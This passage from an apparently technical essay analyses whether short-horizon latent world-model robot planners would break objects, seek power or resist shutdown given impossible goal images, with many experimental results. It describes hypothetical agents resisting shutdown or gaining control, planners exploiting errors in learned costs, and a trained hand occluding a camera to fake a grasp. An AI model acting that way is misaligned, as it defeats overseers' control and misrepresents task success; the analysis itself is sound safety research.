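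But a short horizon also removes a reason for caution. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. A one-step planner doesn't account for lost options, or for a mug that breaks after the forecast ends.

As for the third premise, V-JEPA 2-AC only moves a gripper, so it has no action for copying software or buying computers. It could push a power switch, but its predictor learned from recordings of people steering a robot arm, which are unlikely to show what happens after someone cuts the power. If the model doesn't represent an effect, the planner can't choose a plan in order to cause it. The planner can still cause the effect by accident, so a gap in the model protects better against deliberate sabotage of the switch than against accidents such as breaking a glass.

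Turner and colleagues make a related point about agents with limited knowledge. They describe an environment in which one state leads to more outcomes than another, but two of the first state's outcomes each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An agent searching for these actions by trial and error will almost certainly never find them, so in practice the state with fewer outcomes gives it more power.

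The same difficulty affects the fourth premise. CEM starts from random samples, and few of them are long, precise plans that work. Suppose a plan works only if each of five successive moves falls within a range that one sample in 20 hits. A random sequence then succeeds about once in 3.2 million tries, so a first round of 800 samples would contain a working plan in about one search out of 4,000. Later rounds help only if near misses also score well. CEM can easily find a plan that knocks over a glass, because that takes only one move in roughly the right direction. A better search would make the planner more useful, but it would also find more of the long, precise plans.

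The fifth premise holds for the published planners' cost functions. It is also the easiest to change, because a designer can add a term to the cost function without retraining the world model.

Resisting shutdown therefore fails the second premise and probably the third. Throwing the mug needs little or no preparation, so it can satisfy all five premises if the predictor can roughly predict how a thrown mug moves. The instrumental argument gives little reason to expect current short-horizon planners to seek power, but it does not rule out that they will break things.

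### What replanning changes

Episodes last longer than the short rollouts used to plan them. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 18 moves in a pick-and-place trial, and at 13 cm each they could add up to 2.3 m of travel. Together, the moves may have a result that no single plan was selected to produce.

Suppose the goal image shows a tray at the far edge of the table. Someone has since put a row of glasses between the tray and that edge, and the arm can't lift them. Every 5 cm push brings the tray closer to its place in the image and moves the glasses 5 cm closer to the edge. After seven pushes the glasses are at the edge, and the eighth knocks them off. The first seven pushes made the breakage possible, but the planner chose each one only because it moved the tray. The eighth may get a better score than the others, since the goal image contains no glasses.

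Omohundro and Bostrom describe an agent that takes a step because of what it makes possible later, which a chain of one-step plans can't do. The chain won't move the tray away from the edge to get round the glasses, or push a switch out of reach, unless that step happens to lower the distance by itself. A step that lowers the distance can also prepare for a later one, as when the arm stretched towards the shelf and was then in a position to throw.

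A limit on each move therefore doesn't limit the episode as a whole. A safety check that examines one plan at a time would pass the first seven pushes. A check on the whole episode would have to compare the current scene with the starting scene.

### Value functions and hierarchies restore the long view

Engineers have good reasons to want planners that see further. One common method is to keep the short rollout but score its final state with a value function, which estimates how well things will go from there on. In a Markov decision process, the optimal value satisfies

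$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Since $R(s)$ is the same for every action, the best action in the long run is the one with the highest expected $V^*(s')$. A one-step planner that uses $V^*$ as its score therefore acts like an agent that plans indefinitely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal version: an agent with a discount rate of zero, rewarded with the optimal value function of a far-sighted problem, follows a policy that is also optimal for that problem.

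When the spoon is in a closed drawer, a one-step planner with a good value function opens the drawer, even though no spoon is visible yet, because doing so reduces the number of remaining steps. This is what the user wants. But if the training data included many interruptions, the same function could assign a high value to states in which nobody can reach the switch, and the second premise would then hold even with a horizon of one.

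The effect of an infeasible goal depends on what the value function estimates. If the goal is strictly infeasible, the probability of reaching it is zero from every state, and the number of remaining steps is infinite. A value function that estimated either quantity exactly would score all plans equally, so the planner would not favour drastic ones. A learned approximation probably gives different plans slightly different scores, and the search then favours the plan with the best score.

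By contrast, a value function that estimates future distance can still rank plans when the goal is infeasible. It favours whatever keeps the scene close to the goal image for longest, which might include stopping a person from tidying the scene away. A planner with this value function would satisfy the first two premises, which makes it the most worrying combination for an impossible goal.

A hierarchy of planners has a similar effect. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) gives the example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans in large steps and minimizes the distance to Paris. One of its predicted states, being at the airport, becomes the goal of the level below, which works out how to go down to the street and take a taxi. The lowest level may look only a second ahead, but it is carrying out part of a plan that takes a day. In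 the robot trials of Assran and colleagues, the researchers chose the intermediate goal images themselves, as the top level would in a hierarchy.

A hierarchy can also hide infeasibility. If the user asks for a mug on an unreachable shelf, the top level may set a box standing under the shelf as the first subgoal toward the closest approximation of the request. That subgoal is feasible, so a feasibility test at the lower level would not detect the problem.

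### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, has proposed that designers deal with the fifth premise directly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described an agent with a fixed "intrinsic cost" module that measures the agent's momentary discomfort. A robot's discomfort could come from excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, high power consumption or a low battery. The cost could also be high when the robot wields dangerous tools, and low when people nearby are happy. The module can't learn and nobody can modify it from outside, which is meant to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting.

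The slides of 2023 use the term "guardrail objectives" for immutable cost terms that ensure safety. The planner minimizes them together with the task cost. If $C$ is the task cost, $G_i$ are the guardrail costs and $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, a simple version of the total is

$$C(\hat s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i G_i(\hat s_t)$$

The task cost applies to the final state, but the guardrails apply to every state along the way. In a hierarchy, they apply at every level. LeCun describes the scheme as identical to model-predictive control.

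Guardrails suit infeasible goals well because a plan can gain at most the difference between the present distance and the residual distance, and a moderate penalty can outweigh that gain. With the distances from the mug example, any penalty above 0.02 for throwing makes the harmless pose the better plan, and a penalty above 0.32 makes throwing worse than doing nothing. However, the guardrail must penalize something that happens before the rollout ends, such as an object moving fast. A penalty for broken mugs has no effect if the rollout ends while the mug is still in the air.

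LeCun is optimistic about getting such costs right. In the slides, he calls the fear of a robot takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and denies that intelligence goes along with a desire to dominate. He compares designing objectives to making laws, and expects people to solve the alignment problem through trial and error in sandboxed systems. Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on a desire to dominate, though, since the chess robot resists being turned off only because it is trying to win at chess. LeCun also lists "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the problems still to solve, which is a serious gap in a safety scheme that relies on predicted states.

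### Byrnes's criticism

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that LeCun's 2022 paper never explains how to build an intrinsic cost that would make an agent controllable or kind, and that some of the costs it suggests would do the opposite. An agent that minimizes hunger, measured by its battery charge, has a reason to stop people from refusing to recharge it. Avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity give it similar reasons to gain control over its situation. Byrnes thought removing these three costs wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because useful aims such as designing a better solar cell lead to the same problem.

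The social costs have a different weakness, because they come from a trained network that can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. Byrnes imagines that engineers ask people to rate video frames for how happy nearby humans are and whether anyone is praising the robot, and then train a network to predict the ratings. A room of people strapped to beds, drugged with heroin and thanking the robot might get an excellent score. Both this network and the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the future cost of a plan, have to make predictions about situations far from their training examples. The agent searches for plans with low costs, so it tends to find the situations where the networks are wrong. Byrnes calls this an adversarial problem, with the agent as the adversary.

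The part of this criticism about gaining control applies less to current planners than the part about exploiting errors in a learned cost. V-JEPA 2-AC has no battery cost, curiosity or critic that could give it an incentive to gain control, but a planner can exploit errors without any of these. If engineers gave V-JEPA 2-AC a learned guardrail for fragile objects, CEM would select plans with a low predicted guardrail cost, including plans for which that prediction was wrong. Repeated rounds of search would make it more likely to select such plans.

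One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal variables, not raw images. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the two generalization problems but would make the examples harder for people to label. He also asked how an unchangeable module could keep reading variables that change as the world model learns. A frozen encoder, such as the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, avoids that problem.

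*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes from the same month, proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" to the architecture. It concedes that the result wouldn't be provably safe, and points out that the same is true of training a model on human feedback and of most other practical approaches. Byrnes asks for less than proof. He thinks developers should have a strong reason to expect good behaviour before they continue with the rest of the research programme. LeCun's slides, from two months later, don't address the criticism.

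Byrnes also considers penalizing plans that are too unlike the training data. He sees some promise in this but worries that it would cripple an agent's ability to learn new things and do research. That drawback matters little for a tabletop arm, which doesn't need to invent anything. V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on the size of each move is a crude version of such a limit, but it restricts only the action and doesn't test whether the predicted scene resembles anything in the recordings.

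## Measurements on recorded images of what embedding distance rewards

Researchers can measure which outcomes an embedding distance favours without running a planner. They encode recorded images of states whose true positions they know, then check which embeddings lie closest to the goal's. This shows which near-misses a planner would rate best, though its behaviour also depends on its predictor, its search and the available actions. Recordings mostly show ordinary behaviour, so researchers can learn little from them about thrown or broken objects.

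### The distance loses its direction a few moves from the goal

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested the squared distance that LeWM minimizes. They turned LeWM's training recordings into a graph whose nodes are recorded frames, one for every five simulator steps. Links join consecutive frames, as well as frames from different recordings whose embeddings are nearly identical. They treated the number of links (hops) on the shortest path between two frames as the true distance.

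For each test they chose a goal frame $g$, a frame $h$ hops away from it, and two neighbours of that frame, $u$ and $u'$, of which $u$ is closer to the goal in hops. The ranking accuracy is the probability that $u$ also has the lower latent distance:

$$A(h) = \Pr\big[\,\lVert z_u - z_g \rVert^2 < \lVert z_{u'} - z_g \rVert^2\,\big]$$

An accuracy of 1 means that a lower distance always indicates progress, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In PointMaze-Medium, a simulated maze, the accuracy was 0.99 one hop from the goal and 0.59 six hops away. A goal 200 simulator steps ahead was typically 34 hops away.

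| Environment | Accuracy at 1 hop | Accuracy at 6 hops | Typical hops to a distant goal | LeWM's success on distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium | 0.99 | 0.59 | 34 | 13% |
| Two-Room | 0.99 | 0.50 | 11 | 31% |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 10 | 60% |
| Push-T | 0.91 | 0.74 | 18 | 5% |
| Cube (a gripper and a block) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 13 | 19% |

The graph relies partly on latent distance, which could make the test circular, so Sakib and colleagues repeated it with hops computed from true positions. Accuracy in the maze again fell below 0.55 within six to nine hops. They also ran a version without a graph, which takes a frame from before the goal in the same recording and checks whether the next frame has a lower latent distance to the goal than the previous frame. In the maze, the next frame's distance was lower 98% of the time when the goal was three action blocks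 (15 simulator steps) ahead and 66% of the time at six blocks. At ten blocks it was lower only 32% of the time, so going backwards scored better about twice as often as going forwards.

A better encoder doesn't seem to prevent the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell in much the same way for DINOv2, V-JEPA 2, two image encoders trained with captions, and raw pixels with no neural network. Ten epochs of training in a larger maze raised LeWM's six-hop accuracy only from 0.55 to 0.57. Two places on either side of a wall can look alike from above, and comparing whole images doesn't account for the route between them.

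In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Joyjeet Singh compared latent distance with physical distance in the two-room environment. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for pairs of positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for pairs 100 to 120 units apart. Beyond 150 units it fell to 19.9, so moving away from a distant goal can reduce the latent distance that the planner minimizes. In 26 of the 37 cases where the planner failed to reach a distant goal, it finished farther from the goal than it had started. Poor forecasts don't explain this, because even 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

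Singh then kept the same model but replaced the cost function with a small network that estimates how many steps separate two frames. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the network's estimates were about 24% higher when a wall lay between them, whereas the squared latent distance was about 4% lower. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, which gave less accurate forecasts, the success rate was only 34% with the network and 70% with a simpler cost function based on decoded positions. All of these results come from one environment, with one training run per model.

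These results bear on what "as close as possible" means for an infeasible goal. If someone blocks the door between the two rooms, the planner may score a spot against the wrong side of the wall as very close to the goal. If every reachable state in a maze is many hops from the goal, the ranking of those states is close to chance, so the planner is more likely to move aimlessly than to head steadily toward the goal.

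### Nearby targets, and targets that are briefly out of reach

Graph Anchors, a planner by Sakib and colleagues, keeps LeWM's encoder, predictor and search method. It finds the shortest path to the goal through a graph of frames and aims at a frame a few hops along that path, or at the goal itself if the graph contains no path. It also scores each imagined trajectory by its closest approach to the target frame, which lets the agent pass through without stopping. Success on the 200-step maze goals rose from 13% to 85%. In a separate comparison, changing only the target and keeping LeWM's scoring raised success from 12% to 85%. When the planner still aimed at the distant goal, more than tripling the number of candidate plans and doubling the horizon brought success to only 28%.

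They also explain mathematically why small improvements in direction matter so much. An agent whose decisions make no progress on average moves like a random walk, so the number of decisions it needs grows with the square of the distance to the goal. With steady average progress, the number grows only in proportion to the distance. In the maze, 48% of LeWM's decisions ended closer to the goal, compared with 72% for Graph Anchors.

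On Push-T, success on distant goals was only 30% even with targets three hops ahead. Many links joined recordings in which the block lay in different places, typically 22 pixels apart, with no recorded push connecting the two. The planner therefore often had a target image that it could not reach in the next few moves. When Sakib and colleagues made links between recordings three times as long in the path search, so that paths mostly followed real pushes, success rose to 72%.

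A related planner had the same problem. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) uses path length through recorded embeddings as the planning cost, which rises steadily with physical distance in all four of its tasks. When Sakib and colleagues reimplemented the planner, it reached every 200-step maze goal but only 11% of distant Push-T goals. About two thirds of the hops on its Push-T routes moved the block more than 15 pixels.

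These comparisons happen to test goals that are out of reach for the moment, and such goals led to failure. Nothing in Push-T can break, so the comparisons can't show whether such goals would also lead to damage.

### The robot arm outweighs the object

On Push-T, LeWM ranks neighbouring frames fairly well but solved only 5% of distant goals. It often moved the pusher and left the block behind. When Sakib and colleagues judged progress by the block alone, latent distance ordered pairs of states correctly 54% of the time. The pusher's position accounted for most of the change in the embedding.

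Sakib and colleagues measured this imbalance more directly in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or opening a drawer. They used the planner released by Terver and colleagues, which encodes images with DINOv2. For each task, they placed the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements. In each arrangement, one image showed the hand 5 cm from its goal position with the object in place, and another showed the hand in place with the object just far enough off target to count as a failure. On all nine tasks with an object, the hand error produced the larger embedding distance from the goal, by a factor of 2.6 to 14.

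The exact factor depends on the displacements chosen, because 5 cm is a fixed distance and the limit for success differs between tasks. With raw pixels, the factors ranged from 6 to 35. The direction of the difference was the same in almost every case, and only one of the five image representations, on one of the nine tasks, gave equal costs.

To test whether the imbalance matters in practice, Sakib and colleagues ran the planner with the real simulator in place of the predictor, so that every forecast was exact. The planner solved none of 72 episodes across six object tasks. It succeeded 100% of the time at closing a drawer and 96% at reaching round a wall, two control tasks that only require moving the arm to the right place.

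Then they changed only the goal image, replacing the final scene with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. The planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes, and six of the seven failures were in the pushing task. The embedding distance still rewarded matching the arm more than matching the object, but copying the arm's recorded movements also moved the object. This success rate is an upper limit, because a deployed robot would not have a demonstration of the task it is about to do.

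Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, reached a similar conclusion in simulated reaching, picking and placing tasks. For each of 360 starting states, they executed 300 action sequences in the simulator and encoded the resulting images with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They then ranked the sequences by feature distance and by true progress. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.026, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Feature distance also barely distinguished successful sequences from failures. Given one of each, it ranked the successful one higher 51% of the time.

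Liu and Ding also divided the total distance among parts of the image. The background contributed 64%, the robot 33% and the object 3%. Sakib and colleagues found a much larger share for the robot, 72% to 79% of the squared distance, in Meta-World images where the robot fills about half of the frame. The object contributed little in both studies, but the background's share differed.

### Why a probe can find an object that the distance neglects

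The embedding may contain the object's position even though that position has little effect on the distance. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers fitted to predict some quantity. A probe on the DINOv2 features used in Meta-World located the object to within the tolerance for success on every task. On Push-T, a probe on LeWM's embedding explained 98% of the variation in the block's position. Singh's probe in the two-room environment explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position.

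The two methods use the embedding differently. A probe can ignore most of the numbers and amplify the few that carry the object's position, whereas the distance weights them all equally. As an invented example, take an embedding with two numbers, of which the first is ten times the hand's position in centimetres and the second is the object's position. A probe reads off the second number and is exactly right. If the hand is off by $h$ and the object by $o$, the squared distance is

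$$(10h)^2 + o^2 = 100h^2 + o^2$$

A hand error of 1 cm then adds as much to the embedding distance as an object error of 10 cm. The embedding contains complete information about the object, but the planner would need a different objective to use it.

Sometimes the information is harder to extract, or missing. In Liu and Ding's kitchen scenes, trained readouts predicted the distance between hand and object well (a correlation of 0.94) but object placement hardly at all (0.01). In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a LeWM model in scenes with several objects, where little of the image responds to the agent's actions. No probe could recover the position of the pusher or the objects, and the planner succeeded in under 1% of trials. A new cost function can't repair a model like that, so they had to change how the encoder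 was trained.

Even when the embeddings contain the necessary information, a better cost may not help if the predictor is inaccurate. Sakib and colleagues trained a cost that scores the hand's distance to the object before contact and the object's distance to its target afterwards. With exact forecasts, it raised success on the six Meta-World tasks from 0% to 68%. With the learned predictor, success was almost zero because the predicted embeddings were too imprecise about contact.

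### Rankings among nearly equal plans

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues distinguish what an embedding contains from how well its distances rank plans. They trained several versions of LeWM on Push-T, some of which also learned to predict which action led from one frame to the next. Probe scores were almost the same for all versions, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The differences were largest early in training. After ten epochs, their best version reached 98.7%, compared with the published 96% for LeWM.

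They also measured how well latent cost ranks plans at different stages of a CEM search. For LeWM, the rank correlation between predicted and true cost was 0.40 among the initial random plans, 0.23 halfway through the search, and 0.04 among the 30 finalists. The versions that ranked early plans better did no better at ranking the finalists. In *D-JEPA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note that a candidate closer to the goal in latent space can fail while a more distant one succeeds.

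If the final candidate plans are all about equally good, it hardly matters which one the planner picks. But in the earlier mug example, the gentle plan and the violent one were only 0.02 apart, and a ranking this weak could put either first.

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the ranking is certain to be right, and it becomes harder to meet when the goal is infeasible. Let $c$ be a plan's true cost, such as the distance in centimetres between the final state and the goal state. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and the forecast of the final embedding is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. Then the latent cost lies between $\mu c - \epsilon$ and $Lc + \epsilon$, and plan $i$ is sure to rank ahead of plan $j$ if

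$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\epsilon$$

With a reachable goal, the best plan has $c_i = 0$, so perfect forecasts would guarantee that it beats every other plan. If the goal is out of reach, the best plan ends 10 cm away, and $L$ is three times $\mu$, even perfect forecasts only guarantee that the best plan beats those ending more than 30 cm away, so the planner may choose any plan that ends between 10 and 30 cm from the goal. The 10 cm and the factor of three are invented, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure $L$ or $\mu$. The condition also assumes that the goal image shows a possible state, so it doesn't cover an image edited to show a mug floating in mid-air.

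### Prediction: copying the arm's pose

The measurements suggest how a planner would behave when given several kinds of infeasible goal image, but none of the experiments above tested these predictions with an infeasible goal.

If the goal image shows the arm in a reachable position and an object in an unreachable one, the planner will probably match the arm's position. Patches showing the robot accounted for most of the squared distance in the Meta-World images, so an arm that moved into the right pose could remove most of that distance without touching the object. An automatic check based on distance would also score such a run as fairly successful.

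This makes the thrown mug less likely than the invented numbers suggested. A throw usually leaves the hand away from the pictured pose, and with a real encoder, a hand 5 cm out of place could add more to the embedding distance than the mug's new position removes. A throw would score well mainly if the arm finished its swing in the pictured pose. But because the distance depends so little on the object, an arm moving towards that pose may knock over a glass with almost no penalty. Accidental contact therefore seems a more realistic risk than throwing.

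If users try to avoid the problem by specifying only where the object should be and averaging over all arm poses, the planner may be given a target it can't reach even though the task is feasible. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) explains that this can happen because the average of many embeddings need not be the embedding of any possible scene.

### Prediction: substituting or removing objects

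Suppose the goal image shows a red mug on a coaster, but the red mug is missing and a blue one stands elsewhere on the table. A short calculation shows when moving the blue mug onto the coaster would reduce the embedding distance to the goal. It assumes an L1 distance, an arm that ends in the same pose each time, and image features that depend only on what stands in each place. "Red–empty" means the distance between the features of the red mug and those of the bare surface, and the other pairs are named the same way.

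| Outcome | Cost if the goal image shows the blue mug where it stands | Cost if the goal image shows that place empty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the blue mug alone | red–empty | red–empty + blue–empty |
| Put it on the coaster | red–blue + blue–empty | red–blue |
| Push it out of view | red–empty + blue–empty | red–empty |

In the middle column, the triangle inequality guarantees that leaving the mug alone is at least as good as the alternatives. A squared distance, as in DINO-WM, removes that guarantee. If the blue mug's features lay exactly halfway between the other two, putting it on the coaster would halve the squared distance to the goal.

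In the last column, pushing the mug out of view always scores better than leaving it alone, with either kind of distance. Putting it on the coaster scores better still if a blue mug resembles a red one more than a bare coaster does, as it probably would to an encoder that responds to kinds of object. But a short search can find a push more easily than a grasp, a lift and a careful release, so the blue mug may well end up on the floor. The incentive to push it away exists even when the goal is reachable. A missing object adds to the danger because the planner always has something left to improve.

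It is unclear how strong this incentive is, because objects contribute so little to the distance. A planner may copy the arm's pose and ignore both mugs.

In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, an earlier study of robots that set their own practice goals, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to push a puck whose colour changed in every episode. The reward was the negative latent distance to an imagined goal. A previous method often generated goals that the arm couldn't achieve because they showed the wrong object, such as a red puck when only a blue one was present. The arm trained this way never improved on its initial random behaviour. A version that generated goals to match the first image of each episode did almost as well as an agent with access to the true positions.

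If the agent had substituted the blue puck for the red one by pushing it to the red puck's place, it would have learned to push. The failure therefore suggests that a latent-distance reward doesn't automatically lead to substitution. But this is weak evidence about planners, because the arm learned a policy by trial and error and the two methods also encoded images differently.

### Prediction: changing what the camera sees

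A planner can also reduce the embedding distance to the goal image without bringing the scene closer to the goal. With a fixed camera, the simplest way is to block part of the view with the arm. If the goal image shows an object that is missing from the scene, the arm could cover the place where the object should be. This reduces the distance if the arm's features are closer to the object's features than those of the empty surface are.

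In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. This shows that a reward based on appearance can favour behaviour that only looks correct from the camera's viewpoint. The hand learned this from human judgements over many attempts, whereas a latent-distance planner would have to find such behaviour within a single search, so the case doesn't show how often a planner would do so.

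*Visual-RRT* (2026) gives a milder example, using a planner that compares rendered images instead of embeddings. When the goal pose was farther from the starting pose, the recovered joint angles had larger errors, but the images still matched closely. Different arm poses can look almost the same from one camera, especially when part of the arm is hidden.

A cost that depends only on the object would reward this behavior less. Liu and Ding built one by training a network to estimate an object's position from image features, using the measured movement of a gripper holding the object as the training signal. In images with the arm removed, planning with this cost and exact forecasts solved 15 of 21 placement tasks, as many as planning with the true positions. The best whole-image distance solved 8.

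In one of the 21 tasks, the object was hidden in the goal image. The object-based cost then gave no score, and Liu and Ding counted the task as a failure. Withholding a score is arguably the right response when the object is missing, and a whole-image distance can't do this because it gives a value for any two images. But Liu and Ding took the object's outline from the simulator. A real robot would need another network to find the object, and if that network identified the blue mug as the red one, the planner would still receive a score, but for the wrong mug.

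## Simulator experiments on stalling, and whether stalling protects

Measurements on recorded images suggest that the embedding distance gives a planner little guidance when it is far from its goal. Several teams have run planners that use this distance, mostly in simulators, and found that many stall, meaning they keep acting and replanning without getting closer to the goal. If the goal is impossible, stalling may limit damage because the arm gets nowhere, but that depends on what the arm does while it stalls and on how long engineers leave the problem unsolved.

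### How far ahead a world model ranks actions reliably

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar measured how distant a target can be before a world model stops ranking actions usefully. They combined predictors of 3.75 million parameters with five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2. They tested the combinations on sixteen Meta-World tasks, three of which they left out of the training data.

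The ranking test started from a moment in a successful demonstration, and its target was the frame the demonstration reached $L$ control steps later (one control step is two simulator actions). The model predicted five control steps ahead for the expert's own next actions and for each of 100 random action sequences. Each sequence was scored by how close its predictions came to the target at their closest point. If the model is useful, few random sequences should score better than the expert's. The "plannable range" is the largest tested $L$ at which, on average, at most 10% of them do, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

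On four tasks with doors and drawers, the range was ten control steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five for the other three encoders. Demonstrations of the sixteen tasks took 16 to 53 steps, typically about 33. A predictor 81 times larger made better forecasts but had the same range. The ranges were not longer on 2,958 recordings of a real robot. The released V-JEPA 2-AC model, which had not trained on these recordings, favoured the recorded actions when the target was one frame ahead but was close to chance when it was ten frames ahead.

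The most informative experiment replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so the planner's forecasts were perfect. The planner ran each candidate plan in the simulator, restored the saved state, and scored the plan by the true distance of the hand, gripper opening and object from the target state. It still looked only five control steps ahead, and its targets came from an expert's run of the same episode. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the targets were five steps ahead and in 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. Every episode that succeeded with the farther targets also succeeded with the nearer ones, as did 165 others.

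With targets twenty steps ahead, the planner using the learned V-JEPA 2.1 model reached 40%, and the one using the perfect simulator reached 41%. The two planners used different distance measures, so this doesn't prove that the learned forecasts were harmless. But the perfect simulator's drop from 92% to 41% happened with the same distance measure and search, and with no forecasting errors, so a better world model alone would not have prevented it.

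### Detours and candidates that score alike

One reason for the drop is that progress may require moving away from the goal first. A gripper often has to go up and over an object before grasping it, and a planner that forecasts only the start of this movement predicts that the distance will grow. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Aim Short to Reach Far* that this can stall a planner forever, even if its forecasts are exact and its search always finds the best short plan.

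Their agent moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$. Each action increases $s$ by up to 1/8, and a plan contains five actions, so one plan can advance the agent by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1.5$ this is about 15.3, and it rises to about 20.6 near $s = -0.3$ before falling to zero at the goal. Every plan that moves the agent forward therefore ends farther from the goal than it started, so the best plan is to stay put, and the planner chooses it in every cycle. If the agent can also move backwards, it retreats to about $s = -1.71$ and stays there. By the same formula, if the planner looked 17 actions ahead, its plans would extend past the hump. A series of nearby targets along the curve also leads the agent to the goal.

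*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* shows a similar result in one run in the two-room environment. A planner that minimized latent distance stopped near the wall, while a planner that used a learned estimate of travel time went through the door.

It is less clear how many failures detours explain. Liu and colleagues counted a successful run as including a detour if the agent's physical error rose above its previous low by at least half the success threshold. On Push-T, all 89 of their improved planner's successes included a detour by this measure, but half a threshold is a small distance. In Meta-World, Alrasheed and colleagues found that the latent distance fell almost steadily along expert demonstrations. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM, compared goals behind the wall with equally distant goals in the same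 room. As expected, the planner failed more often on goals behind the wall with one set of trained weights, but not with another.

The other reason applies even when the route is direct. If the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, all short plans end at about the same distance from it. Alrasheed and colleagues measured this at 36 moments of one task. The best random candidate's score was 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3.4% below when it was twenty steps ahead. On three tasks that the planner always failed, using ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 episodes.

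More search can help on shorter tasks. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Search or Scoring?* that most Push-T failures occurred because the search never tried a plan that the cost function would have scored better than the one chosen. Doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into cases where the cost function gave a bad plan the better score.

### A calculation: what CEM does when all plans cost the same

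A short calculation, not a measurement, suggests that a planner using CEM would move arbitrarily rather than do nothing when all its options look equally good. The calculation assumes that the costs are exactly equal.

Take one number in the plan, such as the sideways movement in the first action. CEM starts by sampling it from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. If all costs are equal, the $k$ elites are a random subset of the samples. Their average differs from the old mean by chance, with a variance of $1/k$ times the current sampling variance. Each refit also shrinks the sampling variance by an average factor of $1 - 1/k$, provided the program uses the population formula (dividing by $k$) and doesn't smooth the variance between rounds. After $n$ rounds, the variance of the plan's mean is

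$$\text{Var}(\mu_n) = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^i = \sigma_0^2 \Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^n\Big]$$

LeWM's released planner uses 30 elites and 30 rounds, so the final plan has 0.64 times the initial variance, or 0.8 times the initial standard deviation. This makes it almost as random as a single sample from the starting distribution. Random shifts in the mean accumulate because each round starts from the previous round's mean.

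V-JEPA 2-AC's ten rounds with ten elites give nearly the same standard deviation, 0.81. Alrasheed and colleagues also used ten elites but only three rounds, which gives 0.52. If the program divides by $k-1$ when it computes the variance of the elites, the sampling variance no longer shrinks on average, and 30 rounds with 30 elites give a standard deviation of 1. Clipping samples to a permitted range reduces the standard deviation.

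Random actions partly cancel out. LeWM's planner executes 25 actions before taking a new observation. Over those 25 actions, independent random movements with a standard deviation of 0.8 produce a typical net displacement of $0.8 \times \sqrt{25} = 4$ along each axis, whereas 25 movements of 0.8 in the same direction would add up to 20. If the planner scored all candidate plans equally, the arm would therefore jitter around its position more than it would travel. This is fairly harmless in an empty space, but it could knock over a full wine glass next to the arm.

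Real costs are rarely exactly equal, and CEM uses only their order, so a difference of 0.1% affects its choice as much as one of 40%. Small differences might come from the arm's pose, a shadow or a forecast error. When costs are nearly equal, the planner may therefore make full-sized movements in a consistent direction that has little to do with the goal.

The planner used by Liu and colleagues adds a check after planning. It compares the final plan with the initial one, a block of zeros in the model's action units, and keeps the initial plan unless the final one has a lower predicted cost. Even a tiny predicted improvement is enough for it to choose the new plan.

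### Measured behaviour: some stalled agents stop and others don't

Liu and colleagues also measured stalling in frozen LeWM models, using CEM to plan towards final goals that lay 100 to 150 actions ahead in recordings. They counted a failed run as stalled if the positions relevant to the task changed by no more than a quarter of their success thresholds during the last ten decisions, or about 50 actions.

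| Task | What had to stay nearly still | Stalled runs among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | the cube (1 cm) | 119 of 119 |
| Push-T | the pusher and the block (5 units, and 5° for the block's angle) | 100 of 125 |
| Two-Room | the agent (4 units) | 42 of 126 |
| Reacher | both joints of the arm (0.7°) | 0 of 95 |

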